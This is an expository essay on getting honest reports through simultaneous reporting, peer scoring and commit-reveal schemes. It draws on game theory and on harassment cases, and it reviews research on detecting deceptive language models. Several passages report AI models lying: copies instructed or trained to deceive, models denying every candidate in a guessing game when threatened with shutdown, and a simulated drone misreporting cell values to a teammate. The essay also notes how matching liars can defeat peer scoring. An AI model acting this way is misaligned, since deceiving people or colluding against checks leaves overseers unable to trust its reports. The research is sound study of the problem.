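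In *Sequential Information Elicitation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2004) study agents who all want the group to reach the right answer but would rather not do the work. In one example, four agents each have a hidden value that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they want to know whether all four values are the same. Three can look up their values for free. The fourth has to pay 0.4, and a correct answer is worth 1 to each agent.

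If the verifier asks all four agents simultaneously, the fourth will guess. Its value matters only when the other three are all the same, which happens a quarter of the time, so the group gets the right answer 87.5 percent of the time even if the fourth agent guesses. Guessing is worth 0.875, while looking up the value is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

If the verifier asks the other three first and their values differ, it already has the answer. If they match, it tells the fourth agent so, and that agent's guess would then be wrong half the time. Guessing is worth 0.5 and looking is still worth 0.6, so the fourth agent looks, and the group always gets the right answer.

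The verifier doesn't always need to ask the agents in sequence. If they want to know whether the number of 1s is odd or even, every value matters whatever the others are, so they will all check their values if asked simultaneously. Asking in sequence also isn't always enough. If eleven agents each face a cost of 0.4 to check and want to know which value is in the majority, the first one asked has only about a one in four chance of affecting the answer, and will guess.

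Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz give a method for choosing the order. At each step, the verifier asks the agent with the highest cost among those who would still find it worthwhile to look. This saves low-cost agents for when a single value is less likely to matter. The method gets the right answer every time if any order does.

The example doesn't contradict Jurca and Faltings's proof, because it involves no payments and its agents have no reason to want a wrong answer. Suppose instead that the fourth agent wants the group to believe all four values match, even if they don't. After hearing three 1s, this agent can report 1 and succeed every time. With sealed reports, the agent would have to guess which value the other three shared, and would be right only half the time.

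## Language models checked against one another

Peer scoring requires working out what one rater's report implies about another's. The website could calculate this for the plumber's customers from a few known percentages. Nobody could do that for long written answers to a physics question, because there are too many possible answers to list. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) does the calculation with a language model, a program that produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word. Such a program can calculate how likely any given answer is, however long.

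The answers they score also come from language models. Developers usually test a model on questions with known answers, or have a second model grade its answers. The first method can't be used when nobody knows the answer, and the second fails when the model can mislead its grader.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Several models, the participants, answer the same question separately. A further model, the expert, then scores each answer by comparing it with the others:

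1. The expert sees the question and calculates the probability of the answer that one participant, the target, gave.
2. It reads the answer of another participant, the source, and calculates the probability of the target's answer again.
3. The source scores the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
4. The procedure repeats for every pairing of source and target, and for every expert if there are several.

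Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below 30, and the expert is too weak to work it out. The target has correctly answered "ten". The expert first gives that answer a probability of 10 percent. After reading one source's list of the ten primes, the expert raises the probability to 50 percent, so that source scores log(0.5/0.1), or about 1.6. After reading another source's argument for "eight", the expert lowers the probability to 5 percent, so that source scores log(0.05/0.1), or about -0.7.

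The score rewards prediction, which isn't quite the same as agreement. A source that solves a tricky problem correctly may also show the expert where a weaker participant is likely to go wrong, and can then score well even though the target gave a different answer.

The participants must answer without seeing one another's work. If the target could copy the source, the source's answer would predict the target's almost perfectly, even if both were false.

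The expert must state its probabilities honestly, though it doesn't need to know the right answer. The method therefore gives the expert its own score, the sum of the logarithms of its two probabilities. This score is highest on average when the expert reports what it believes. Qiu and colleagues didn't use it in their experiments. They relied on small models as experts, reasoning that weaker models tend not to be deceptive.

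### What the theorems cover

In this theory, a participant is honest if it submits the answer it arrived at, even if that answer is wrong. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the participants and experts have the same beliefs about how the answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward.

The second part matters because the plumber's customers could sometimes earn more by all reporting bad service. Here, a plan like that earns nothing. If every participant always answers "ten", the expert can predict the target's answer without reading the source's, so its two probabilities are equal and the score is zero.

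Models trained on different data may not share the same beliefs, so a second theorem drops that assumption. It supposes instead that the beliefs of participants and experts are random draws from one population and don't differ without limit. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, if the numbers of participants and of experts are both at least:

(16*K*/*ε*) × log(*K*/*ε* + |*A*|/*δ*)

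*K* limits both how strongly one answer can affect the probability of another and how far beliefs can differ. *ε* is the largest gain from lying that the verifier will tolerate, and |*A*| is the number of possible answers. With *K* = 1, *ε* = 0.1, *δ* = 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula gives 720 participants and 720 experts. For free text of up to 1,023 characters, it gives almost 800,000 of each.

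The experiments used a handful of participants and often a single expert. Smaller groups may work perfectly well, since the theorem says only how many are enough, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments. (The theorem also covers a slightly different version of the score, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.)

Both theorems concern participants that deceive alone, and Qiu and colleagues say they don't consider collusion. The theorems also assume that participants try to score highly. A model that was never trained on these scores has no incentive to raise them, so the theory doesn't predict how it will answer.

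### Honest and deceptive copies

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first deliberately damaged Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, which roughly measure its size), by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. The scores came from an expert model about a sixtieth the size of Llama-3.1-8B and were computed without correct answers. This second round of training restored most of the accuracy lost in the first and worked better than training on the grades of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

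Four copies of the Llama model produced the scored answers, and only one was instructed to deceive. The experiment therefore resembles the case the theorems cover.

Other experiments tested whether the scores could be used to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones without any training. A judge that simply graded each answer did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer scoring still worked when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew.

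Qiu and colleagues explain this result by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so the informant's testimony changes little. A weak juror depends on the testimony, so an honest informant helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of damage, which widens the gap between the two scores.

Size isn't the only factor, though. In one set of tests, the expert scored two copies of the same model, one instructed to be honest and the other to deceive. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the honest copy scored higher, for Qwen2.5 participants.

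| Expert | 7B participants | 3B participants | 1.5B participants | 0.5B participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 0.36B | 78.5 | 80.4 | 65.5 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 80.3 | 76.2 | 74.3 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 76.9 | 75.0 | 73.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 44.3 | 54.2 | 62.4 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 74.1 | 74.6 | 80.6 | 74.7 |
| Mistral, 7B | 67.3 | 65.3 | 67.1 | 57.8 |

The three smallest experts do better with larger participants, roughly as the juror story predicts. But the 7B Qwen expert does about as well as those three, while the 3B expert is barely better than chance and sometimes worse. The size gap doesn't explain these results. A verifier would have to test several experts on questions with known answers before trusting one, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

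Telling right answers from wrong ones is harder than telling honest copies from deceptive ones. With a 0.5B expert, the scores correlated at 0.19 with correctness on individual questions. With a 7B expert the correlation was -0.16, so wrong answers tended to score slightly higher. The correlation for a 7B judge's grades was 0.24. Qiu and colleagues fairly point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome are always low, but this doesn't explain why one was negative. Averaging by subject gives higher figures and shows where the method fails. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and -0.56 in general knowledge.

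In most of these tests, the deceptive models had been told to deceive. Qiu and colleagues found the same trend with a model that had learned, during ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people. The trend also held when they mixed participants from different model families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, to check that the expert wasn't just rewarding similarity to the majority.

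The scores also depend on how many copies are deceptive. In groups of four Llama copies with a 7B expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

In the prime number example, two answers earn 1.6 from each other if they match and -0.7 if they don't. One liar among four participants therefore gets a total of -2.1. If three of the four give the same false answer, each liar gets 2.5 and the honest participant gets -2.1. The deceptive copies in the experiment hadn't agreed on anything, but they were copies of one model, which can make false answers predict one another almost as well as an agreement would.

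### Can rewards discipline AI agents?

Bergemann and colleagues want to control what AI agents do as well as what they report. In their model, an agent's type describes what it can do, what it wants and what it believes, including what it believes about the other agents. All the agents report their types simultaneously, and each earns a peer score, as Mia and Noah did. Each agent's payment also cancels whatever an agent of the reported type would have gained from its actions, and includes an infinite penalty for departing from the verifier's plan.

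This can enforce any plan the agents are able to carry out if the two conditions from the last section hold, namely that different types hold different beliefs about the other agents and that rewards are unlimited. It is enough to multiply the scores by *M*/*D*, where *M* is the most an agent could gain by misreporting and *D* is the squared distance between the beliefs of the two types that are hardest to tell apart. The conditions are connected because this multiplier grows as those beliefs get closer.

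Mia gave Noah a 2/3 chance of reporting H when she had observed H, and was certain he would report H when she had observed L. Between the two cases, the probabilities she gave to H and L each differ by 1/3, so *D* is 2/9 and a multiplier of 4.5 is enough to offset a gain of 1. If she had given H a probability of 50 percent in one case and 51 percent in the other, *D* would be 0.0002 and the multiplier would have to be 5,000. If the two probabilities had been equal, no multiplier would work.

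Bergemann and colleagues say that current AI agents may lack sophisticated beliefs about one another's beliefs, and that "we simply don't know". In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had language models play simple games against a partner they couldn't see. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy, or a person, changed what it wrote about the partner but had little effect on its choices. This matters because a score that relies on an agent's expectations works only if those expectations affect what the agent does.

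Even a model with clear expectations might fail the first condition, because a model that wants to follow the verifier's plan and one that doesn't could easily expect the same reports from everyone else.

Unlimited rewards are more plausible for AI agents than for bidders or plumbers' customers, because a reward in training is only a number and can be made as large as desired. But the training method in Qiu and colleagues' experiment uses the scores only to decide which of two answers is better, so multiplying every score by 5,000 wouldn't change the training. Their results are encouraging evidence for peer scoring, but they don't show that Bergemann and colleagues' conditions hold.

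### One conversation in several copies

A verifier can also check a model against itself. In *Lying to Win* (2026), Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues had three language models play a guessing game. Each model chose an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and had to stick with it. It then answered a few yes-or-no questions that narrowed the list.

At that point, the researchers copied the whole conversation into parallel threads, one for each candidate. In the first thread they asked whether the object was the apple, in the second whether it was the banana, and so on. An honest model should say yes in exactly one thread. If it said no in all of them, at least one answer had to be false, and the researchers counted the game as deceptive.

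In some games, the instructions said that the model would lose if the user found the object. In others, they said that the model would be shut down if it lost.

| Model | No incentive to lie | Told it could lose | Threatened with shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0% | 1.28% | 26.72% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0% | 0.32% | 42.00% |

The zeros in the first column suggest that the models weren't simply losing track of the object, since the same models never denied every candidate on the same lists when they had no reason to.

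Copying the conversation into parallel threads gives each copy of the model no access to the others' answers, much as a detective questions Ruth and Owen separately. In a single conversation, a model that had already denied the apple, the banana and the orange could infer that only the pear was left.

In this game, the researchers could have exposed the same lies more simply by asking each model only about its chosen object, which it had to write down at every turn. Parallel threads would be more useful where models keep no such record, but the result would be harder to interpret, because a model that hasn't written down a choice may never have made one. Its four denials might show only that it was making up answers as it went.

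The method also depends on asking each copy a different question. The candidates exclude one another, so only some combinations of answers are consistent. If every copy had been asked about the apple, four matching denials would have revealed almost nothing.

### An agent with no one to contradict it

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* describes an experiment without any comparison of reports, in which 72 of 128 reports were false. Two simulated drones explored a grid whose cells were worth between -1 and 2 points. Each round, a coordinator chose four cells and sent their true values to the first drone, which reported on them to the second. The second drone picked a cell using only this report, and the first then chose from the remaining cells. Both had instructions to maximize the team's score first and their own second.

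In one round, the four cells were worth 2, 1, 0 and -1. The first drone reported that the cell worth 2 was worth 0, and that the cell worth 1 was worth 2. The second drone chose the cell it believed was worth 2 and got 1 point. The first drone took the cell that was actually worth 2. The team still earned 3 points, the most it could have, so the lie served the first drone's second goal without hurting its first.

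In each of the eight runs, between 37.5 and 75 percent of the reports were false. Most of the false reports were small changes, typically a 2 reported as a 1 or the reverse.

The coordinator knew the true value of every cell but had no channel to the second drone. A single message between them would have exposed every false value, and the researchers later counted the false values by making the same comparison. The experiment had no version with such a channel, so it can't show how much less the first drone would have lied if it had expected a comparison. The guessing game can't show this either, because the models there didn't know about the parallel threads.

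### What a second model adds

A second report is useful only if it could have differed from the first, but even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

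Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. Better models may therefore be worse at checking one another than their accuracy suggests. A more recent paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), finds that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

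Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what these shared mistakes do to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of *k* judges is worth this many independent ones:

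*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise that number above 2.6.

When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was correct 90.9 percent of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of all the questions, almost the same as the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes more cleverly made little difference, even with access to the correct answers. In the study of Colombian law, the best model also beat the majority vote of 15 models, by 90.5 percent to 84.3 percent.

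These comparisons are slightly unfair to the panels, because the researchers identified the best judge after seeing the results. A verifier that doesn't know in advance which model is best might still prefer a vote. And the sentences in Kohli's tests come from a collection built to study disagreement, so some "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

Asking one model repeatedly has the same problem. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), models predicted the results of experiments comparing two versions of something. Sixteen predictions from one model were worth between 1.9 and 2.6 independent predictions. Replacing half of them with predictions from a second model made no clear difference.

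A calculation shows how much this weakens agreement as evidence. Suppose two models each answer 70 percent of four-option questions correctly and give the same answer to a question. The middle row below uses Kohli's correlation of 0.39 and Kim and colleagues' 60 percent, which come from different tests, so it is only an illustration.

| The two models | Both right | Both wrong in the same way | Chance that the shared answer is right |
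|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49% | 3% | 94% |
| Correlated errors | 57% | 10% | 85% |
| Exact copies that always agree | 70% | 30% | 70% |

Agreement between exact copies adds no evidence that their answer is correct. If the verifier's confidence in the answer is 70 percent after one copy's report, it stays at 70 percent after the second, or the hundredth. Agreement doesn't help detect lies either if whatever leads one copy to lie leads the others to tell the same lie.

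Agreement between different models is stronger evidence than that. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), however, concludes that agreement across model families is not in itself evidence of correctness, after finding that models from two companies shared some of their most confident errors. That analysis was exploratory and used only 46 questions. In Kohli's larger test, unanimous answers were right much more often than the panel's answers overall, so agreement was some evidence of correctness, though far weaker than nine independent opinions would have been.

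### The same answer without a word

Models also tend to give the same answer when there is no correct one. This matters for a detective's unexpected questions, which work because two liars are unlikely to make up the same detail. Ballestero and colleagues asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things like a city, a color or a positive number. Some had to give any valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's.

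| Instruction | Two people gave the same answer | Two copies of a model gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% |

Copies of the same model agreed almost twice as often without trying to match as people did when they were trying. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies, but still matched 36 percent of the time when they had no reason to.

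The models' answers also changed with the instructions. When asked for any positive number, they answered "1" only 5.8 percent of the time, but when told to match a partner, they answered "1" 78.8 percent of the time. Game theorists call such an answer a focal point because it stands out and each player can expect the other to notice that. Some models did very badly when told to give different answers. Copies of Gemma3-27B still gave the same answer 93 percent of the time.

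In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models often matched or outperformed people, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions when they were trying to coordinate, apparently because many of the obvious answers were cultural. Models from the same family coordinated best, and longer reasoning didn't help.

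Shared inputs can also align choices. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave four separate calls to one model the same irrelevant identifier. All four calls made the same yes-or-no choice in 91 percent of groups with GPT-6 Sol and 88 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 19 and 22 percent, respectively, for independent choices.

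A detective who questioned two copies of a model instead of Ruth and Owen would need to allow for how often copies give the same answer. Suppose each of the five questions is as open as "name a city", and every question has the average match rate. Two people trying to match would succeed on all five about 0.3 percent of the time. Two copies of a model would match on all five about 19 percent of the time if they were trying to, and about 7 percent if they weren't. Matching answers would then be weak evidence that the copies had seen the same thing.

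Copies of a model can still provide useful reports if each has different information. For example, two copies could read different halves of a company's accounts and report figures that should add up, so a mismatch would suggest that at least one figure is wrong. Before relying on a match, the verifier could follow the advice in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* and test the models on cases where it already knows the answer, to see whether they agree with one another much more often than they are correct.

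## Accusers who report at the same time

An abusive manager chooses how to treat each employee and can anticipate how somebody will compare their accusations, whereas two customers of the same plumber have related experiences whether or not anyone compares their ratings. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, model several potential victims who decide simultaneously whether to accuse one person. They find that if the punishment is severe, considering the accusations together can make them nearly worthless as evidence.

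### The decision to accuse

Suppose Nina and Tess work for a manager who can harass either of them, both or neither. Each knows only how he treated her. A panel, the verifier here, sees who has accused him and fires him if it thinks the chance that he harassed at least one of them is above 80 percent. At exactly 80 percent, it may fire him or keep him. The manager gains 1 from each offense and loses *L* if the panel fires him.

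Each employee also has a private grudge against the manager, *g*, which is negative if she likes him. Seeing him fired is worth *g* to an employee he left alone and *g* + *b* to one he harassed. If she accuses him and he keeps his job, he retaliates, which costs her *c*. Let *p* be the chance that her accusation gets him fired, assuming that he would otherwise stay. She accuses him if *p* times the value of seeing him fired is at least (1 − *p*)*c*. The grudge she needs is therefore:

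- *c*(1 − *p*)/*p* if he left her alone
- *c*(1 − *p*)/*p* − *b* if he harassed her

Nobody in this model tells the truth for its own sake, so an employee with a strong enough grudge will accuse him falsely. (Pei and Strulovici also include a few employees who accuse or stay silent whatever happened, so that every combination of reports is possible. The calculations below leave them out.)

If Nina is the only employee, *p* is the same whether or not the manager harassed her, and the two thresholds differ by exactly *b*. As the punishment grows, *p* falls in equilibrium, and only people with unusually strong grudges accuse. Such grudges get rarer quickly as the threshold rises, so the fixed difference of *b* separates true accusations from false ones more sharply. With a severe enough punishment, an accusation is almost perfectly informative and the manager almost never offends.

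Retaliation is useful here because it discourages people with weak grudges from reporting. If *c* were zero, the thresholds would stay at 0 and −*b* no matter how severe the punishment was.

### What changes with two employees

With two employees and a severe punishment, the argument runs as follows:

1. The panel fires the manager only if both employees accuse him. Suppose one accusation were sometimes enough. A second accusation makes it more likely that he harassed somebody, so two would get him fired for certain. Each offense would then add enough risk that he would never offend. But the panel would know this and ignore all accusations, which would leave him free to offend.
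2. He harasses at most one employee. When it takes two accusations to get him fired, a second offense adds more risk than the first. In equilibrium he is indifferent between no offenses and one, so a second isn't worth it.
3. The employees' information is therefore negatively correlated. If he harassed Nina, she can infer that he left Tess alone, and Tess is then less likely to accuse him. If he left Nina alone, he may have harassed Tess.
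4. A harassed employee therefore has a lower *p* than one he left alone. This raises the threshold for true accusations relative to the threshold for false ones, and the gap between them shrinks below *b*.

As *L* grows, the gap shrinks toward zero. The accusations then barely change the panel's belief, so that belief can reach 80 percent only if it was already close to 80 percent. The chance that the manager harasses somebody therefore approaches the panel's standard of proof.

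The effect is already large at moderate values. Let *b* be 1 and *c* be 0.1, let grudges follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let *L* be 291. Solving Pei and Strulovici's equations gives these equilibria:

| | One employee | Two employees |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a harassed employee accuses | 9.3% | 15.9% |
| Chance that an employee he left alone accuses | 1.0% | 8.6% |
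| Chance that the manager harasses somebody | 30% | 69% |
| Panel's belief that he did, if nobody accuses | 29% | 67% |
| Panel's belief that he did, if everybody accuses | 80% | 80% |

With two employees, the panel's belief is 67 percent if both stay silent and 80 percent if both accuse, so their reports make little difference. A false accusation is more likely to get the manager fired (6.8 percent) than a true one (4.8 percent), because the false accuser's colleague is more likely to be a victim.

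Both kinds of employee accuse more often than a lone employee would, so the problem is not free-riding, where each leaves the accusing to the other. Pei and Strulovici prove that adding more employees makes each more likely to accuse, makes the accusations less informative even taken together, and makes an offense more likely.

### Serial offenders and positive correlation

The argument depends on the manager holding back to avoid a second accusation. Some harassers don't hold back, and their victims' experiences are positively correlated. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, an earlier version of the paper, Pei and Strulovici (2019) add a small proportion of managers who harass everyone. An equilibrium in which accusations are nearly uninformative still exists, because a victim thinks she is probably the only one. A serial harasser can therefore get away with harassing both employees.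 But there may be other equilibria in which accusations are more informative and offenses rarer, so the outcome depends heavily on what victims believe about the manager who harassed them.

A lower punishment can produce positive correlation between the offenses even without serial offenders. For some intermediate values of *L*, a single accusation can get the manager fired, and the first accusation adds more to that risk than the second. Once he has harassed Nina, he has less to lose by harassing Tess too, so he harasses both or neither.

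Nina can now infer from her own experience that Tess is also a victim and so is more likely to accuse the manager. A victim therefore worries less about retaliation than a false accuser does, which widens the gap between their thresholds beyond *b*. Pei and Strulovici show that the chance of any offense can be close to zero if retaliation is severe enough and the punishment is suitable. But a manager who does offend has two victims instead of one. The punishment also has to fall within a range that depends on how much he gains from an offense, which the panel may not know.

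### If one employee speaks first

The problem remains if the employees speak in turn. If Nina speaks first, she still has to guess whether Tess will support her, and a victim has reason to be pessimistic. If Nina says nothing, Tess won't accuse him either, since one accusation isn't enough. Pei and Strulovici call this a cold start, in which few people have spoken and nobody wants to be first. Later accusers can face a similar problem if they don't know how many accusations the panel requires.

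Pei and Strulovici make this argument informally. Speaking in turn should help in one respect, because once Tess has heard Nina accuse the manager, Tess no longer has to guess what Nina will do. Tess's thresholds for true and false accusations then differ by the full *b*, and only Nina's decision is distorted.

In a revision of *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2021) note that private conversation between the employees makes coordination easier but also makes two matching accusations less informative.

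### Changing what the panel does

One remedy is for the panel to consider each charge separately, as criminal courts usually do. It then fires the manager only if it is sure enough that he harassed Nina, or sure enough that he harassed Tess. In equilibrium, the two offenses are independent, so Tess's accusation is no evidence about Nina's case. Two accusations are twice as likely to get him fired as one, so he has no reason to stop at one victim, and neither employee can infer anything from her own experience about the other's. The gap between the thresholds returns to *b*, and in the 2020 model, offenses again become rare as the punishment grows.

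This rule can be hard to defend after the fact. Suppose the standard of proof is 50 percent. One manager has almost certainly harassed exactly one of two employees, but the chance that he harassed either one in particular is 49.5 percent. Another manager faces a single charge that is 51 percent likely to be true. Under the rule, only the second manager loses his job. A company under public pressure might not stick to it.

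The 2021 revision finds that separate charges aren't always better. It asks which rule leads to the fewest offenses, given a limit on the proportion of fired managers who are innocent. Retaliation costs now vary and can be close to zero, so even under separate charges there is a limit to how informative accusations can become. With grudges distributed as in the example and a very severe punishment, victims are about 2.7 times as likely to accuse as other employees. The formulas then give the following expected numbers of offenses per manager:

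| Largest acceptable share of innocent people among those fired | Both employees must accuse | Separate charges |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Requiring both accusations makes it more likely that the manager harasses somebody, but prevents him from harassing both. This rule is better here if the acceptable share is below about 23 percent. The numbers of offenses are high because the panel's only evidence is accusations that may be false.

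Another remedy is to pay an employee who accuses alone. Pei and Strulovici show in the 2019 version that a payment of *c*, which exactly offsets the retaliation, removes the need to coordinate and makes accusations informative again. But somebody has to fund the payments, and they are easy to abuse. For example, Nina, Tess and the manager could agree that only Nina will accuse him, that he won't retaliate, and that the three of them will split the money.

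Fining one employee to pay the other doesn't work well either. The fine has to fall on whoever stays silent when her colleague reports, which gives each employee a new reason to copy what she expects the other to do. Crémer and McLean's side bets for bidders fail here because they rely on people with different private information having different expectations. Two employees whom the manager treated alike have the same expectations about their colleague, even if only one of them has a grudge.

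### Holding accusations until they match

The remedies so far leave a lone accuser exposed. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes giving accusations to a trusted intermediary instead. A victim of sexual harassment could file a complaint with instructions to pass it on only if somebody else accuses the same person. The nonprofit Callisto has offered a similar matching service, which makes a report official only when at least two people name the same perpetrator.

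A summary of the proposal by Women in Astronomy (2014) describes two problems it addresses. The first person to make a public accusation suffers the strongest attacks and can't be sure that anyone will follow. Those who follow may be accused of copying the first. With escrow, the first accuser doesn't have to come forward alone. Escrow also makes the reports simultaneous even if people file them years apart, so accusers, like separated accomplices, can't match their stories unless they have talked.

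Pei and Strulovici object that escrow protects false accusers too. Somebody with a grudge can file a complaint at no risk and hope that another person, truthfully or not, names the same manager. If escrow removes all retaliation, any employee with a grudge above zero will accuse him. In the example, half of the employees he left alone would accuse him, compared with 84 percent of those he harassed. Harsher punishment doesn't change either figure, so accusations never become highly informative.

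This objection assumes that matching accusations carry no risk. But if two complaints match and the panel still doesn't fire the manager, both accusers are exposed to retaliation. In that case the risk no longer depends on whether a colleague speaks up, because an unmatched complaint stays secret. The thresholds for true and false accusations again differ by *b*, as they do with a single employee. The same values of *b*, *c* and *L* then give these results:

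| | No escrow | Escrow, no retaliation at all | Escrow, retaliation if a matched complaint fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a harassed employee accuses | 16% | 84% | 45% |
| Chance that an employee he left alone accuses | 9% | 50% | 13% |
| Chance that the manager harasses somebody | 69% | 70% | 54% |

Escrow doesn't help in the second case but helps somewhat in the third. The result also depends on how common grudges are, and half of all employees is a lot, especially when any grudge is enough to make somebody lie. If the average employee liked the manager, so that her grudge was two standard deviations below zero, only 2 percent of the employees he didn't harass would accuse him, compared with 16 percent of those he did. With *L* raised to 400 to make up for the rarer accusations, the chance of harassment would be about 36 percent even without any retaliation.

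Leaks are a more serious threat. If unmatched complaints sometimes reach the manager, a lone accuser again risks retaliation and has to guess what her colleague will do. Pei and Strulovici's result for very severe punishments holds as long as there is some such risk, however small. They add that leaks are especially likely when the accused is powerful and well connected.

Pei and Strulovici cite Keith Hiatt of Berkeley's Human Rights Center, who warned that the matching requirement could entrench the attitude that women need corroboration to be believed. A manager with only one victim also has little to fear from a service that acts only on matches.

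### Who receives the reports

An escrow works only if its operator is honest. An operator who sided with the manager could warn him about a complaint, and one who wanted him fired could tell a second employee that a complaint was waiting for a match. Either leak would end the secrecy that made the reports worth comparing.

Strulovici examines this problem in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, using the two blood samples that sports authorities take from an athlete. Suppose one laboratory tests sample A and publishes the result, and a second laboratory then tests sample B. Testing costs money, and neither laboratory cares whether the athlete took drugs. The second laboratory has the only remaining sample, so it can skip the test and report whatever suits it without being contradicted. The first laboratory then has no reason to run its test either, because no later report will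 depend on the truth.

Adding samples doesn't help if their number has a known limit. With a thousand samples, whoever might test the last one can lie safely, which removes the reason to test the one before it, and so on back to the first. Strulovici proves that no system of rewards based on the reports can prevent this. When evidence never runs out, as with a mathematical proof that anyone can recheck, a system can reward checkers whose findings later checks confirm.

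Simultaneous reports can avoid the problem of the last sample. If both laboratories report at the same time, a sports agency can reward them for matching results, much as peer scoring rewards raters. Each laboratory then has a reason to test its sample if it expects the other to do the same.

Simultaneous reporting helps only if the agency doesn't coordinate the reports itself. If it wants the athlete banned, it can tell both laboratories to report a positive result and then reward them for agreeing. The athlete has no recourse, because the tests have used up both samples. Somebody could investigate the agency, but the investigator would report after it, and the problem of who checks the last report would return.

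A final investigator whom everyone trusts to find and report the truth would solve this, as long as some evidence remained. Earlier reporters would have a reason to be accurate, because somebody could expose them. Even if they thought there was only a 1 in 100 chance that the investigator was honest, rewards and penalties about a hundred times as large could have the same effect.

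## Reporting over a network with delays and lost messages

Messages sent over a network never arrive at exactly the same time, so an agent who waited could read the others' reports before reporting. Agents can prevent this by keeping their reports secret until the deadline, and they can do so without trusting an escrow operator.

*Verifiable Secret Sharing and Achieving Simultaneity in the Presence of Faults* (Chor, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1985) describes the ideal arrangement as a room in which everyone has a blackboard. Everyone writes a message while the light is off. When the light comes on, they read one another's boards, and nobody can change a message after that. People can still whisper in the dark, so the room doesn't prevent collusion, but if somebody keeps their message to themselves, nobody else's message can depend on it.

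Cryptography can give a network nearly the same properties. (Like the room, it makes reports simultaneous, but it can't make them describe the same moment.)

### Commit and reveal

Suppose the detective questions Ruth and Owen in a group chat, where each can see what the other posts. They can still answer simultaneously:

1. Ruth writes down her answer, "north wall", and adds a salt, a long random string that she keeps secret for now.
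2. She puts the answer and the salt through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of characters. She posts only this string, called a hash, and Owen does the same with his own answer and salt.
3. At a fixed deadline, the detective stops accepting hashes.
4. Ruth and Owen then open their answers by posting them with the salts. The detective hashes each answer and salt again and checks that the result matches the earlier post.

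A good hash function is practically impossible to run backward, so Owen can't work out Ruth's answer from her hash. Finding two texts with the same hash is also practically impossible, so Ruth can't change her answer after seeing his. Cryptographers call these properties hiding and binding.

The deadline matters as much as the hash. If Owen blamed his connection and the detective accepted his hash late, Owen could read Ruth's opened answer before committing to the same one.

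### Guessing and copying

Without the salt, the hash would hide very little. If the table could only have been against one of four walls, Owen could hash all four answers and see which result matched Ruth's post. A computer could find even a five-digit number this way in well under a second. A salt of 128 random bits has more than 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try with each answer.

But Owen can copy Ruth's answers without knowing them. He can post a copy of her hash, wait for her to open hers, and then post the same answers and salt. Their reports would match on all five questions, just as if he had heard her speak first. To prevent this, the detective can require each of them to put their own name in the text before hashing it, so that Owen's copy would open to a text with Ruth's name in it.

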